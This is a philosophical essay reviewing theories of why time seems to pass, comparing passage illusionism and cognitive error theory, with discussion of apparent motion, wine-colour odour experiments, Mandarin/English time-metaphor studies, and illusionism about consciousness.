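She then applies this to ordinary change. When a leaf wilts, the brain receives information from when the leaf is crisp and later from when it is wilted, and it "fills in" the flow between them, as it does with the dots. So the flashing dots produce two illusions, that a single object is moving and that its movement has a flowing character. When a real ball rolls across a table, the first illusion is absent, but Paul thinks the second remains. She explains our sense of moving into the future similarly, and compares it to sitting in a stationary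 train and feeling it move forwards because the train alongside is moving backwards.

Paul also uses the dots against dynamists. When the flashes are far enough apart, people see one dot and then another, without any flow. Yet the flashes still happen one after the other, so if time robustly passes, it passes in both cases. The flow that people see must therefore depend on the spacing of the flashes. A dynamist can accept this about the dots and deny that it applies to every experience of time. Paul presents her account only as a possibility that further research could confirm or refute.

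The main problem is getting from apparent motion to robust passage. Hoerl points out that we can describe everything illusory about the dots without mentioning passage. There seems to be one object when there are two flashes, and it seems to travel continuously when nothing travels. But a rolling ball is one object and does travel continuously, so we make neither error when we watch it. The dots show that the brain can make us see motion where there is none, but not that our experience is mistaken when the motion is real.

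This seems right to me, and philosophers may also have misdescribed the dots. Hoerl (2026), in *Time Perception*, questions whether people have any visual awareness of a dot at the midpoint of the path. They clearly have an impression of movement, but it also seems obvious to them that nothing was ever in the middle. If they have no such awareness, the brain may not be filling in a moving dot. *Theories of apparent motion* (2016) argues more generally that philosophers have relied on an outdated understanding of apparent motion.

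Paul could look for support in the waterfall illusion. If you watch a waterfall for a while and then look at something stationary, it seems to move. Some philosophers claim that it seems to move without seeming to change its place. This would suggest that when we see motion, we experience something more than an object being in different places at different times. But an experience of motion without change of place is still an experience of motion, so it does not follow that we experience events as becoming objectively present, which is what Paul needs.

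### Distrusting the present

*Does it really seem to us as though time passes?* describes a different mechanism, proposed by Hohwy, Paton and Palmer. They assume that the brain perceives the world by comparing hypotheses about what is causing its sensory input, and that the most probable hypothesis given that input determines what we consciously see. But the world keeps changing, so the best hypothesis now may not be the best one a moment later. The perceptual system therefore begins to lower a hypothesis's probability and consider alternatives as soon as it settles on that hypothesis.

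Suppose you see a cat sitting on a wall. Your perceptual system settles on the hypothesis that the cat is sitting still, but almost immediately starts treating it as out of date and testing others, such as that the cat is getting up. Hohwy, Paton and Palmer think this constant replacement of hypotheses creates our experience of change, and with it the sense that we are heading towards the future or that the future is coming towards us.

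One might object that time also seems to pass when nothing around us is changing, for example while we stare at a blank wall. Miller suggests a reply on their behalf. The perceptual system expects change, so it mistakenly keeps lowering the probability of its current hypothesis even when the wall stays the same.

We may not need this theory to explain why perception changes while the input stays constant. Miller, Holcombe and Latham note in *Temporal phenomenology* that scientists traditionally explain this by *perceptual adaptation*, in which a sensory system's response to an unchanging stimulus changes over time. For example, a smell that was strong when you entered a room may be barely noticeable ten minutes later. Adaptation doesn't require the brain to weigh hypotheses.

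Even if Hohwy, Paton and Palmer are right about perception, their mechanism may not produce an experience as of robust passage. A system like this represents how things are now and expects them to be different soon. It thereby represents only anodyne passage, because "now" can just mean the time at which the system is operating. To represent robust passage, it would also have to represent one time as objectively present for everyone. Miller argues more generally that passage illusionists can't explain how our capacities for detecting features of time would give rise to such a representation.

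A cognitive error theorist could accept the same mechanism but say it explains a false belief instead of an illusion. Jenann Ismael's account shows how easily one mechanism can be used to explain either. She points out that we represent our lives from a particular moment, at which past decisions are fixed and future ones are open. At later moments, we represent some of those open decisions as fixed. She thinks this is why the future seems to approach and the past to recede. Miller, Holcombe and Latham observe that when Ismael discusses why the future seems open, she sometimes describes an illusion and sometimes people mistaking features of their own point of view for features of time.

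### What error theorists have to explain

Hoerl, Braddon-Mitchell, Natalja Deng, Adrian Bardon, and Miller and her colleagues all deny that experience represents robust passage. They think it represents something real, such as events succeeding one another. Deng, for instance, thinks we experience passage, but only the anodyne kind. *The Passage of Time is Not an Illusion* (2023) describes an "emerging consensus" that belief in passage comes from a cognitive error, though it also defends that position. Some philosophers who deny that experience represents robust passage think that only theorists, not ordinary people, make a mistake about it.

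A cognitive error theorist has to explain a false belief rather than an illusion. Normally, if someone believes that she has an experience as of a red tomato, the best explanation is that she has one. An error theorist can't give this kind of explanation for the belief that we experience time passing. She also can't say that people believe time passes because they experience it passing.

Hoerl uses the hands of a watch to explain why time is said to seem to pass. You can see the second hand move, but the hour hand moves too slowly for that, so you can only see where it is and remember that it was somewhere else. The second hand therefore looks "animated" in a way that the hour hand does not. Hoerl thinks we are aware of the same kind of thing in both cases, which is that the hand is in different places at different times. We perceive this directly with the second hand but have to rely on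 memory with the hour hand. He thinks some philosophers go wrong by concluding that we must see something more than this in the second hand's movement.

Hoerl plausibly explains how a philosopher could go wrong when comparing two experiences. It seems less likely that everyone who feels time passing has made the same mistake, and Hoerl is mainly trying to explain why philosophers make it. Miller, Holcombe and Latham suggest two broader explanations. People may infer what their experience is like from a prior belief that time passes, or they may misdescribe their experience because of the language they use.

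Alternatively, the belief that time passes might not rest on apparent evidence from experience. Hoerl calls this a *rationalist* approach in his discussion of Ismael's work. Someone deciding whether to write a letter has to think of it as something that doesn't exist yet and that she can bring into existence. Once she has written it, nothing can change the fact that she did. On this approach, thinking of events as coming into being is part of thinking of oneself as an agent. Hoerl doubts that we could dismiss such a belief as a mere matter of perspective, since we would still be agents while making that judgement. This approach would help to explain why people believe that time passes, but it would not show that the belief is false. An error theorist would also still need to explain why people think they *experience* passage.

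### Should we presume that experience is accurate?

Error theorists also have a general argument for locating the mistake in belief. Miller sets it out without committing herself to its conclusion. They presume that our experience of time, whatever it represents, is usually accurate. Some aspect of it could always be wrong, but they think this is very unlikely. If they are right, either time robustly passes or experience does not represent it as doing so. Physics gives us reason to doubt that time passes, so we should investigate the second option.

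Apparent motion does not undermine this presumption, because it is an occasional error that we can discover by slowing down the flashes. Passage illusionists propose that experience is wrong all the time and for everyone, which is much more surprising.

There may be other errors of this kind, though. Hoerl mentions that nerve signals take time to travel, so we perceive events slightly after they happen, yet experience them as happening now. If experience presents an event as simultaneous with our experience of it, then it is always slightly wrong about time. An error theorist could reply that experience isn't so precise, and that "now" covers a short period that includes the delay. That may be true, but she would then be deciding what experience represents partly by what would make it accurate. Someone who doesn't already share the presumption has no reason to accept this.

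The usual evolutionary reason for trusting perception doesn't apply to robust passage. An animal that misjudges the speed of a predator will probably be eaten, so we have good reason to trust perception about speed. An animal that falsely represented time as robustly passing, however, would escape just as often as one that didn't. But evolution gives us no reason to expect a representation of robust passage either. Passage illusionists have to show that it would arise as a by-product of something useful, and the mechanisms they have offered so far don't clearly produce it.

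The most important difficulty is that cognitive error theorists also attribute a widespread mistake to people. If we should presume that perception is generally right, why shouldn't we presume the same about people's beliefs about what they perceive? The argument works only if perception deserves more trust than those beliefs do.

In the case of time, it probably does, because people disagree so much about what their experience is like. Braddon-Mitchell says that, as far as he can tell, his experience does not represent robust passage. He adds that about 80 per cent of beginning students have agreed with him in informal surveys, although he puts little weight on this. If everyone has the same kind of experience, many people must be wrong about theirs.

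Braddon-Mitchell considers the possibility that what an experience represents depends on what a person is disposed to infer from it. Someone who has thought like a dynamist for many years might then really have experiences that represent robust passage, while a committed non-dynamist would not. Both could be right about their own experiences. But the dynamist's experiences would be no evidence for her theory, since she would have them only because she had been thinking in line with it.

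I think the presumption gives error theorists a modest advantage. It doesn't outweigh the testimony of people who insist that they feel time flowing, unless there is also a good explanation of why they would say so if they didn't feel it.

### A feeling of flow that represents nothing

Giuliano Torrengo's view allows error theorists to take this testimony more seriously. He thinks our experience has a "flowy" character but does not represent time as flowing. Miller compares this to taking off your glasses. Everything looks blurry, but the world itself doesn't seem to have become blurry. Similarly, Torrengo thinks the flow seems to belong to our experience rather than to the world.

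If Torrengo is right, people who say they feel time flowing are reporting something real about their experience. They are mistaken only if they conclude that experience represents time as robustly passing. There is no illusion, because a feature of experience that represents nothing about the world can't misrepresent it. Torrengo can therefore explain why the supposed experience of passage is so hard to dismiss without having to explain how experience could represent something that does not exist.

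Torrengo's view requires experiences to have felt qualities that don't represent anything. *Representationalists* deny this, because they think that what an experience feels like is just a matter of what it represents. Miller, Holcombe and Latham are sympathetic to representationalism but don't assume it. A representationalist could say that the flowy character represents ordinary change, but then it would no longer be the kind of feeling Torrengo describes. Illusionists about phenomenal consciousness would go further and deny that experience has any flowy feel at all.

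## How false beliefs about experience could arise: inference and misdescription

Miller, Holcombe and Latham suggest two ways people could come to believe falsely that they experience the robust passage of time, and Miller sets out both again in *Does it really seem to us as though time passes?* *Inferentialists* think people work out what their experience must be like from what they already believe about time. *Misdescriptionists* think people describe their experience in words that don't fit it and then believe the description. Neither explanation identifies the brain mechanisms that would produce the false belief.

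### Inferring what an experience must be like

Someone who sees a lemon normally believes that a lemon is there because of how things look to her. Inferentialists think that the order is reversed in the case of time. People first believe that time passes and then draw a conclusion about their experience, roughly as follows:

1. Time passes.
2. I believe that time passes because of what I experience.
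3. So my experience represents time as passing.

Inferentialists think this inference is *sub-personal*, meaning that a process in the person's mind carries it out without her being aware of it. She has no memory of reaching the conclusion, so she may well think she is just noticing what her experience is like.

Error theorists think the second step is false, so they have to explain why people accept it. Miller's explanation is that our experience of change, unlike imagining a blue cow, seems to present things outside us and to respond to them directly. We usually get our beliefs about such things by perceiving them, so it is natural to assume that we got our belief that time passes in the same way. And if our experience makes us believe that time passes, it presumably represents time as passing, since otherwise it would give us no reason to believe this.

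People could make a similar mistake about more ordinary beliefs. Suppose your sister tells you that a neighbour is unfriendly, and a year later you still believe it but have forgotten that she told you. You have met him a few times, so you assume you formed your opinion then and conclude that he must have seemed cold, though he may have seemed pleasant. You can't go back to those meetings to check, but you can attend to your experience of time whenever you like, so an inferentialist has to explain why doing so doesn't correct the mistake.

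The whole causal chain looks like this:

*talk of time passing → belief that time passes → belief that experience represents time as passing*

The last arrow also depends on the belief in step 2, about where the belief in passage came from.

Passage illusionists are hard for this account to explain. Paul does not believe that time robustly passes, but she does believe that her experience represents it as passing. If people infer the second belief from the first, we might expect her to have given up both. An inferentialist could reply that she made the inference long before she had any views about physics, and that people often keep a conclusion after giving up the premises. That is true, but Paul has thought about her experience of time much more carefully than most people think about their old conclusions. The inferentialist could also say that some part of Paul's mind still treats time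 as passing. This may be true, but it would make inferentialism much harder to test, because we could no longer find out whether someone believes that time robustly passes by asking her.

### White wine dyed red

Miller, Holcombe and Latham support inferentialism with an experiment on the smell of wine. In *The Color of Odors* (2001), Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu first used software to analyse about 15,000 tasting notes, including 7,000 by the critic Robert Parker. The tasters mostly compared the smell of red wines to dark things, such as cherries, prunes and chocolate, and the smell of white wines to pale things, such as lemon, straw and butter. The researchers suspected that the tasters chose these words partly because of the wine's colour.

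In one experiment, 54 oenology students at the University of Bordeaux compared a white Bordeaux with a red one. Each student listed words for the wines' smells, then said which wine had more of each smell. A week later, the students got their own lists back in alphabetical order, along with a glass of the same white wine and a glass of that white wine dyed red. They mostly described the dyed wine with the words they had used for the real red, and avoided the words they had used for the white.

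Morrot and colleagues also checked whether the dye had a smell. They gave 50 other people sets of three opaque glasses and asked them to pick out the one that was different. These people were right in 120 of 300 trials, and guessing would have given about 100. Morrot and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell the wines apart, but people who were only guessing would do this well about one time in a hundred. The dye may therefore have made a slight difference, but it would be surprising if that were enough to change people's descriptions from lemon to cherry.

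On the inferentialist interpretation, the students believed from its colour that the wine was red, believed that its smell was part of their reason for thinking so, and unconsciously inferred that it smelled like a red wine. The second step is not very convincing, because the wine was in a clear glass and they had no need to think that they knew its colour from its smell. More probably, they just expected a red wine to smell of red fruit. Their belief would still have affected what they said about their experience, but not through the three-step inference that inferentialists describe.

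It is also unclear whether the students had a false belief about their experience. They had to choose one of the two glasses for every word on their lists. A student who couldn't smell any difference would still have had to say which wine smelled more of cherries, and colour was the obvious thing to go by, so some answers may have been guesses.

Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), in *How to transform the odor of a white wine*, avoided this problem by asking people to rate how strong each smell was. They used a white wine, the same wine dyed red, and a real red. People still rated the smells typical of red wine as stronger in the dyed wine than in the undyed one. They also rated all three wines in black glasses, which hid the colour. In that condition, they found some of the red-wine smells in the white wine, though more weakly than in the red.

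Twistel and colleagues suggest that the dye works by directing attention. A white wine has some of the smells that people associate with red wine, and seeing a red colour leads them to attend to those smells, which they then perceive as stronger. If this is right, the dye changed what people experienced and they described the change correctly, so they had no false belief about their experience. They may not even have been under an illusion, since the smells they noticed were in the wine.

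Morrot and colleagues interpreted their results in two ways that are hard to combine. They call the effect "a real perceptual illusion" and compare it to the way a small object feels heavier than a large one of the same weight. But they also think it arises when people put a smell into words. Their reason is that people associate colours with smells differently when they don't have to name the smells. If the effect does arise when people name smells, the experiment is better evidence for misdescriptionism than for inferentialism.

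People can often tell a wine's colour by smell alone. Morrot and colleagues estimate that people who can't see a wine identify it correctly as red or white about 70 per cent of the time. Given eighteen wines in dark glasses, both experts and novices identified the reds and whites by smell, but not the rosés. So the smell probably gave the Bordeaux students some evidence that the dyed wine was white. Either the colour changed how the wine smelled to them, or they disregarded how it smelled when they chose their words.

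Brain imaging gives some support to the first possibility. Activity in parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, which responds to smells, increases when people see a colour they think matches an odour. But these areas also respond to how pleasant a smell is, so the colour may only have made the smell more pleasant.

A simple follow-up would be to tell people about the dye and ask them to smell the wine again. If they still smelled cherries, that would suggest the colour affects perception, as with the Müller-Lyer lines. If the smell of cherries disappeared, the students had more likely been relying on a belief about the wine. So far, the wine experiments show that what people say they smell can depend on what they see, but they are not a clear example of a false belief about experience.

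### Misdescribing an experience

Misdescriptionists think that talk of time passing has two separate effects:

*talk of time passing → belief that time passes*

*talk of time passing → wrong description of experience → belief that experience represents time as passing*

On this account, the way people talk leads them to believe both that time passes and that they experience its passage. The second belief doesn't come from the first. This makes Paul's case much easier to explain, because she no longer believes that time robustly passes, but she still speaks English and may still describe her experience in words that suggest passage.

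The sunrise example shows how misdescribing an experience could lead to a false belief about it. Suppose a woman on a beach at dawn sees the gap between the sun and the horizon widen, and her experience accurately represents this relative movement and nothing more. She tells a friend, in ordinary English, "I watched the sun rise", which attributes the movement to the sun. She then takes her words literally and comes to believe that it looked to her as though the sun was climbing while the Earth stayed still.

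Inferentialism would not explain this case well. The woman knows that the sun doesn't go round the Earth, so she has no belief about the sun from which to infer that it looked as if it was rising. The words "sunrise" and "sunset" could mislead her about her experience even though they don't mislead her about astronomy.

One could object that when someone watches a sunrise from a beach, her experience does represent the sun as moving, because the beach feels perfectly still under her feet. In that case she is under an illusion but describes her experience correctly. A misdescriptionist needs some reason, apart from the word "sunrise", to think that she misdescribes her experience instead.

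If descriptions of experience depend on vocabulary, they are also less useful as evidence. Miller argues that people may describe their experience of time differently because they have different theories, concepts or words, so we can't settle what that experience represents by asking them. This applies to error theorists' descriptions too. Braddon-Mitchell speaks the same language as Paul but says his experience does not represent robust passage. Perhaps he has learned to describe it more carefully, but a passage illusionist could equally say that Braddon-Mitchell's theory has led him to misdescribe it.

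### Time in English and Mandarin

Misdescriptionists also need evidence that the way people talk about time can affect how they think about it. Miller cites research on English and Mandarin. English speakers mostly use horizontal metaphors for time, as when they say that good times are ahead of them or that a difficult year is behind them. Mandarin speakers use horizontal metaphors too, but they also often use vertical ones, calling last month the "up" month and next month the "down" month.

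In *Does Language Shape Thought?*, Boroditsky (2001) tested whether these metaphors influence people even when they aren't using them. She tested 26 native English speakers and 20 native Mandarin speakers, all in English. They looked at pictures of objects arranged horizontally or vertically and answered questions about where the objects were. They then judged whether a sentence such as "March comes earlier than April" was true. The English speakers answered the questions about time an average of 172 milliseconds faster after horizontal pictures. On questions with the words "earlier" or "later", the Mandarin speakers were 156 milliseconds faster after vertical pictures.

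In a second experiment, with 25 people who spoke both languages, Boroditsky found a stronger vertical preference in those who had started learning English later. The third experiment is the most relevant to misdescriptionism, because it changed how people talked. Boroditsky taught 70 English speakers to say things like "Monday is above Tuesday" and gave them 90 practice questions. They then also answered "earlier" and "later" questions 77 milliseconds faster after vertical pictures. This suggests that a new way of talking about time can quickly give people a new way of thinking about it, regardless of the rest of their culture.

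Other researchers could not reproduce Boroditsky's results. Chen reported four failed attempts in *Do Chinese and English speakers think about time differently?* (2007), and January and Kako reported six more in *Re-evaluating evidence for linguistic relativity* (2007). A later review, *Do mandarin and English speakers think about time differently?*, adds a failed replication by Tse and Altarriba. Chen also found that Mandarin speakers use horizontal metaphors for time more often than vertical ones, and argued that Boroditsky therefore had no reason to expect a vertical preference.

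In *Do English and Mandarin speakers think about time differently?*, Boroditsky, Fuhrman and McCormick (2011) accept some of this, acknowledging that follow-up studies, including some from their own laboratory, had mixed results. They think the original pictures were part of the reason. The questions asked which object was "ahead" or "behind", while the pictures showed the objects side by side, so the task mixed up two horizontal directions. But they reject Chen's point about frequency. Vertical metaphors made up 36 per cent of the spatial metaphors for time in Chen's sample of written Mandarin, and they are rare in English. Mandarin speakers therefore use them more than English speakers do, which is what matters for comparing the two groups.

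Boroditsky and colleagues then gave 181 people a different task. Each person saw two photographs, for example of Woody Allen at different ages, and pressed one of two keys to say whether the second showed an earlier or a later time than the first. For some people, one key was above the other. Mandarin speakers took an average of 1,475 milliseconds when the "earlier" key was on top and 1,645 when it was at the bottom. English speakers took about the same time either way. All the Mandarin speakers reported reading only horizontally, from left to right, so the direction of writing is unlikely to explain the difference.

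This is better evidence than the 2001 experiments, because the task didn't involve sentences about time and the researchers tested more people. But it compares two groups who differ in more than their language, and it has no equivalent of Boroditsky's experiment teaching people a new way of talking. *Does it really seem to us as though time passes?* cites Boroditsky's work and Chen's as one body of evidence, without discussing the conflict between them.

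Even if all these results were reliable, they would fall far short of establishing misdescriptionism. The participants judged which of two things came earlier, and non-dynamists agree that March comes earlier than April. Someone who pictures the months in a column has no more reason to believe in robust passage than someone who pictures them in a row. No one in these experiments described what it was like to experience time. The results therefore show at most that language can influence how people picture the order of events, not that it changes their experience or gives them false beliefs about it. A more useful study would ask people whether time seems to them to pass, and compare speakers of languages with many metaphors of passage to speakers of languages with few.

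### Where talk of passage comes from

Both explanations start from the way people talk about time, so error theorists have to say why people talk this way. The way we talk about the sun is easy to explain, because people used to believe that it went round the Earth and we have kept their words. Error theorists can't just say the same about time, because they would then have to explain the old belief about time without appealing to any experience of passage.

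Miller, Holcombe and Latham answer that we would need to talk in roughly this way even if time did not pass and nobody had any experience of it passing. People have to speak and act from a particular point in time. To catch a train, you need to know not only that it leaves at noon on 4 May but also whether it has already left. Languages therefore need some way to distinguish past from future events and to mark the present. Many use tense, as in "left" and "will leave", along with words such as "yesterday" and "tomorrow" and phrases such as "next Christmas". Chinese has no tense, but it does have such words.

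Miller, Holcombe and Latham call a language *minimally passage-friendly* if it has these resources, as they note all actual languages do. A language can also be *substantially passage-friendly*, depending on how much it uses metaphors of movement. The two main kinds are *moving time* metaphors, in which time or events move towards us ("his death is approaching"), and *moving ego* metaphors, in which we move towards them ("he is nearing his death").

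They think that these metaphors are an easy way to describe how our point of view changes, an idea related to Ismael's account of decisions. Suppose that on Monday you are wondering whether to accept a job, and on Friday you remember both wondering about it and accepting it. On Monday you can't remember anything about Friday. You can conveniently sum this up by saying that the decision was coming closer and is now behind you, whether or not there is any robust passage.

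A dynamist could object that this explanation relies on passage after all, since perhaps we remember earlier points of view at later ones, and not the other way round, because time passes. Miller accepts that she has not ruled this out, but she sees no reason to believe it. Many philosophers think they can explain without mentioning passage why causes come before their effects, and why we have memories and records of the past but not the future. If they are right, error theorists can use the same explanation. Passage illusionists also assume that our point of view changes in this way, so the objection would not help them.

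A more serious gap lies between talking about time in this way and believing that it robustly passes. We also talk about space from a particular point of view, using "here", "there" and "the next town", but hardly anyone concludes that one place is objectively here. We say that prices rise and that a road runs along the coast, and nobody expects to see them move. An error theorist has to explain why our words about time mislead us when these others don't.

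She could point to a difference in how we share "here" and "now". If you phone a friend in another city, you each use "here" for a different place, which makes it obvious that what the word refers to depends on the speaker. But you both use "now" for the same time. You can also go back to a place you have left, but not to last Tuesday. So people might understandably come to think of the present as something in the world that is the same for everyone. This explanation seems plausible, but it depends on what human life is like as well as on language.

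The error theorist also has to explain why people believe in robust passage in particular. Someone who says that Christmas is approaching may mean only that it is fewer days away than it was last week, which is true and involves only anodyne passage. Passage illusionists explain the metaphors differently, saying that people talk about time as moving because it seems to them to move. People would probably use much the same metaphors on either view, so the metaphors give us little reason to prefer one to the other.

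### Is the error a projection?

Language is not the only possible source of the belief. In *The Passage of Time is Not an Illusion*, Adrian Bardon argues that we should think of the error as a kind of *projection*. He takes his definition from Peter Kail, who thinks that someone's belief about the world is a projection if it meets four conditions:

- The best explanation of the belief doesn't mention the facts that the person believes in.
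- She doesn't form or keep the belief by inference.
- The explanation depends on facts about her own psychology.
- She can't tell from how the belief strikes her that this is its explanation.

For example, an angry person's mood alone may lead her to believe that Russell is angry, even if he is calm. She will probably say that she can see it in his face.

Bardon distinguishes two kinds of projection. In *direct projection*, people mistake a quality of their own experience for a feature of the world. On one traditional view of colour, we do this whenever we think a tomato is red in itself. Arthur Falk explains the belief that time passes in a similar way. He thinks the mind constantly replaces old perceptual information with new, and that people mistake this "whoosh and whiz" for something happening to the events they perceive. Bardon also counts Torrengo's "flowy" feeling as an example.

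In *indirect projection*, people misunderstand their experience because of another part of their psychology, such as a mood, a bias or a way of thinking about themselves. Someone who lacks confidence may hear contempt in everything her colleagues say. This explanation doesn't require a special feeling that she mistakes for part of the world, so even representationalists can accept it.

Bardon thinks calling the error an "illusion" encourages people to look for a nonexistent experience of time's passage. Normally, someone who has an illusion could have had an accurate experience in better conditions. For example, a white shirt that looks blue under a coloured lamp looks white in daylight. Bardon thinks better conditions wouldn't help with passage, because robust passage is not the sort of thing anyone could experience. But he accepts that some cases are unclear, such as the McGurk effect,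 in which seeing a speaker's lips can change which syllable people hear.

He treats the wine experiment as a fairly clear case of projection. He thinks the dye gave the tasters a misleading visual experience but did not affect how the wine smelled to them. (He describes them as professional tasters, although they were undergraduates.) If Twistel and colleagues are right about attention, he is mistaken about the smell, and the wine case is more like the McGurk effect.

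Bardon also classifies Miller's explanations as indirect projection. As he understands her, we think of ourselves as beings who experience a changing present, so we take our experiences to be experiences of one. This classification fits misdescriptionism reasonably well, but it is harder to reconcile with inferentialism, because Kail's second condition excludes beliefs that people form by inference. Bardon could reply that a sub-personal inference doesn't count, since the person never consciously makes it. But "projection" would then cover almost any unconscious route to a false belief and would tell us little about how the error happens.

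Bardon's claim that philosophers are reaching a consensus also depends partly on how he classifies them. He includes Le Poidevin, Ismael, Prosser and Callender, who have all used the word "illusion" for what they describe. He may be right that some of them would do better to call it an error. But Le Poidevin thinks we simply see time passing, so it is odd to count him among those who deny that we have any such experience.

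Another objection to projection is that it attributes a very widespread mistake to people. Sydney Shoemaker argues, in the case of colour, that we should normally interpret an established way of talking so that it could be true. Paul Boghossian and David Velleman reply, in a passage Bardon quotes, that we should try to avoid attributing "inexplicable error", not widespread error as such. This seems right, but error theorists then need a good explanation of the particular mistake, and calling it "projection" doesn't explain it.

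Some of the accounts Bardon discusses offer explanations that don't begin with language. Callender thinks that we imagine ourselves as a single self that lasts through one event after another. We can then easily picture this self moving through time, or events flowing towards it. Nick Young thinks the belief comes from the feeling of always having to do something, whether moving, thinking or concentrating. We feel pushed along, and we wrongly attribute the pushing to time.

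Young's proposal has an advantage over inferentialism and misdescriptionism because it explains why people are so sure that they can feel something. They can feel their own activity. The proposal also accounts for the blank wall case, since we go on thinking while we stare at the wall. But Young counts so many things as activity that it is hard to find a waking person who isn't active, which makes it hard to check whether time would still seem to pass without the feeling of activity.

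## Where illusionism and cognitive error theory differ

According to cognitive error theory, people have a false belief about how they experience time, which could come from an unnoticed inference, a misleading metaphor or a feeling of constant activity. Illusionists about phenomenal consciousness also think people are wrong about their own experiences, but they usually blame introspection and treat the false belief as one of its effects.

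Suppose a man listening to a clock says that he can hear time passing and that each tick has a dry, sharp feel. A cognitive error theorist thinks that his hearing presents one tick after another without representing robust passage, and that his only mistake is believing that it represents such passage. A passage illusionist thinks that his hearing does represent robust passage, as he believes, and so misrepresents time. Illusionists about consciousness are more interested in the dry, sharp feel. They think that his hearing may represent the ticks accurately, but that when he attends to his experience of them, introspection represents that experience as having a felt quality it lacks.

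Cognitive error theorists think people are wrong about what their experiences represent, while illusionists think people are wrong about which properties their experiences have. The two groups also place the mistake in different mental states, although this difference is less clear-cut. If introspection leads directly to judgements, as Frankish allows, the illusion is hard to tell apart from a false belief, but that belief would still be about felt qualities and not about what experience represents.

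### Four views compared

The table's definitions of the two views about consciousness come from Frankish, and its definitions of the two views about time come from Miller. Comparing all four views goes beyond those definitions, as do the second-column entries for the views about time, which are inferred from how defenders of those views usually write.

| View | Are there phenomenal properties? | What is misrepresented? | Which state contains the error? | What is left correct? |
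|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage illusionism | Usually assumed | Time, as robustly passing | Perceptual experience | The belief that experience represents robust passage |
| Cognitive error theory | Usually assumed | Experience, as representing robust passage | A belief about experience | The experience |
| Weak illusionism | Yes | Phenomenal properties, as private or ineffable, for example | Introspection | That experiences have felt qualities |
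| Strong illusionism | No | Experience, as having phenomenal properties | Introspection, or the judgements it leads to | That experiences occur, and much of what they represent about the world |

In *Does it really seem to us as though time passes?*, Miller distinguishes what an experience represents from whether it is accurate. Passage illusionists and cognitive error theorists disagree on both points, so their theories can't both be true of the same experience. In principle, though, passage illusionism could be true of watching the second hand of a clock, while cognitive error theory could be true of lying awake in the dark.

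We can also ask Miller's two questions about introspection. Weak and strong illusionists agree on the first, that introspection represents experiences as having felt qualities, but disagree on the second, how much of this representation is accurate. Strong illusionists think that introspection and the beliefs based on it are both wrong about these qualities. Someone could instead deny that introspection represents any felt qualities, which would be a cognitive error theory of consciousness itself.

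### Why passage illusionism is not illusionism about consciousness

As Miller describes them, passage illusionists think that the experience in question has a phenomenal character, or feel, and deny only what it represents about time. Their view therefore differs from illusionism about consciousness, though it can sound like that view applied to one kind of experience.

Some of them even rely on how experience feels. Barry Dainton agrees with Paul that time does not robustly pass outside the mind, but Hoerl reports that Dainton also thinks a form of passage "exists in the realm of appearances". This seems to require that our experiences really have a flowing character, which is the sort of thing a strong illusionist would deny.

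Frankish does not discuss this case, but if we applied his illusionism to time, we would get a different view. The man's hearing would be accurate about the ticks and would not represent robust passage. But when he attended to his experience, introspection would misrepresent it as having a flowing feel. This resembles Torrengo's view that experience has a "flowy" character, except that Torrengo thinks the character is real.

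This view differs from passage illusionism because the error is about the man's experience, not about time. It also differs from a cognitive error theory because introspection would keep representing a flow whatever he believed. That could explain why the impression of flow persists when people attend more carefully to their experience, which inferentialists find hard to account for. But its defenders would have to say why introspection represents a flow at all, so they would face a version of the illusion problem.

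### What is the false belief about?

Cognitive error theorists say that we have a belief about our experience that is false because it doesn't match the phenomenology we really have. Miller describes their task as explaining how we could have "a pervasive false belief about the content of certain of our phenomenal states". She assumes that we have these states, and that they have some content other than robust passage.

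Strong illusionists can't make this comparison if "phenomenology" means the felt qualities of experience. They think there are no such qualities, so nobody can be right or wrong about which ones the experience of time has. An error theorist might say to the man with the clock, "It really feels like just one tick and then another." A strong illusionist would reply that this is as mistaken as the man's own description, because both describe a feel that his experience doesn't have.

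The two theories disagree about what counts as judging an experience correctly. An error theorist can tell people to set aside their theories about time and attend to what their experience is like, whereas a strong illusionist thinks the illusion arises through that kind of attention.

This affects cognitive error theory only as its defenders usually state it. What an experience represents may not depend on its having any feel, so an error theorist might not need phenomenal properties.

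### Misleading names

The names of these views make them harder to tell apart. In *Temporal phenomenology*, Miller, Holcombe and Latham call passage illusionists "Phenomenal Illusionists". Frankish uses "the phenomenal illusion" for the illusion that experiences have phenomenal properties. So a "phenomenal illusion" in the literature on time is normally a real phenomenal state that misrepresents the world, while in Frankish's sense it involves no phenomenal properties. Miller later changed the name to "phenomenal passage illusionism", but she did so because someone could hold that experience misleads us about things other than passage.

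The word "error" can also mislead. Miller counts Hoerl as a cognitive error theorist, but Hoerl uses "error theory" as a name for passage illusionism, which he argues against. A reader who knew only the names could easily conclude that he was attacking his own position. His usage makes sense, because philosophers also use "error theory" for the view that our experience attributes colours to objects that have none. In this sense, strong illusionism would be an error theory about introspection.

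Miller, Holcombe and Latham mention that some people call cognitive error theory "veridicalism", because it implies our experience of time is accurate. Dynamists also think our experience of time is accurate, so the name would suit their view just as well. Asking whether a philosopher thinks we experience passage doesn't help tell the views apart either. Miller notes that Thomas Sattig presents his view as an account of how we experience the flow of time, although it doesn't require robust passage or any illusion.

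"Illusion" is also ambiguous in the literature on consciousness. In his reply to critics, Frankish says that illusionists use the word in two ways. It can refer to a distorted introspective representation, which may still be useful, as a simplified map is. It can also refer to the mistaken judgement that we are acquainted with an inner world of felt qualities. He combines the two by calling phenomenal consciousness "a theoretical illusion built on an introspective caricature". An illusionist who says that consciousness is an illusion may therefore mean either the caricature or the theory.

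### Can someone hold more than one of these views?

A phenomenal realist can easily accept a cognitive error theory of passage. She can say that hearing a clock has a feel, that the experience represents only a succession of ticks, and that people wrongly believe it represents more.

But some realists would have difficulty accepting cognitive error theory. Suppose a realist is a representationalist, who equates how an experience feels with what it represents, and also thinks that nobody can be wrong about how their own experiences feel. Then it seems that nobody can be wrong about whether their experiences represent robust passage, but error theorists think people are wrong about this.

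She could reply that we know the feel perfectly well without knowing that description of it. Someone can know exactly how a tune sounds and still be wrong about whether it is in a minor key. This reply seems reasonable, but it greatly weakens her claim about infallibility, because we would know how our experiences feel without being able to trust what we say about them. Realists who think we can be wrong about our experiences don't have this problem.

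An illusionist can also accept a cognitive error theory of passage if she understands "phenomenology" in terms of what experiences do. Frankish expects sensory states to be representations that carry information about a stimulus, such as its position and intensity. The man's auditory states could represent the order of the ticks and the gaps between them without representing one tick as objectively present. If he believes that his hearing represents robust passage, his belief is false because of what those states represent, whether or not they have a feel.

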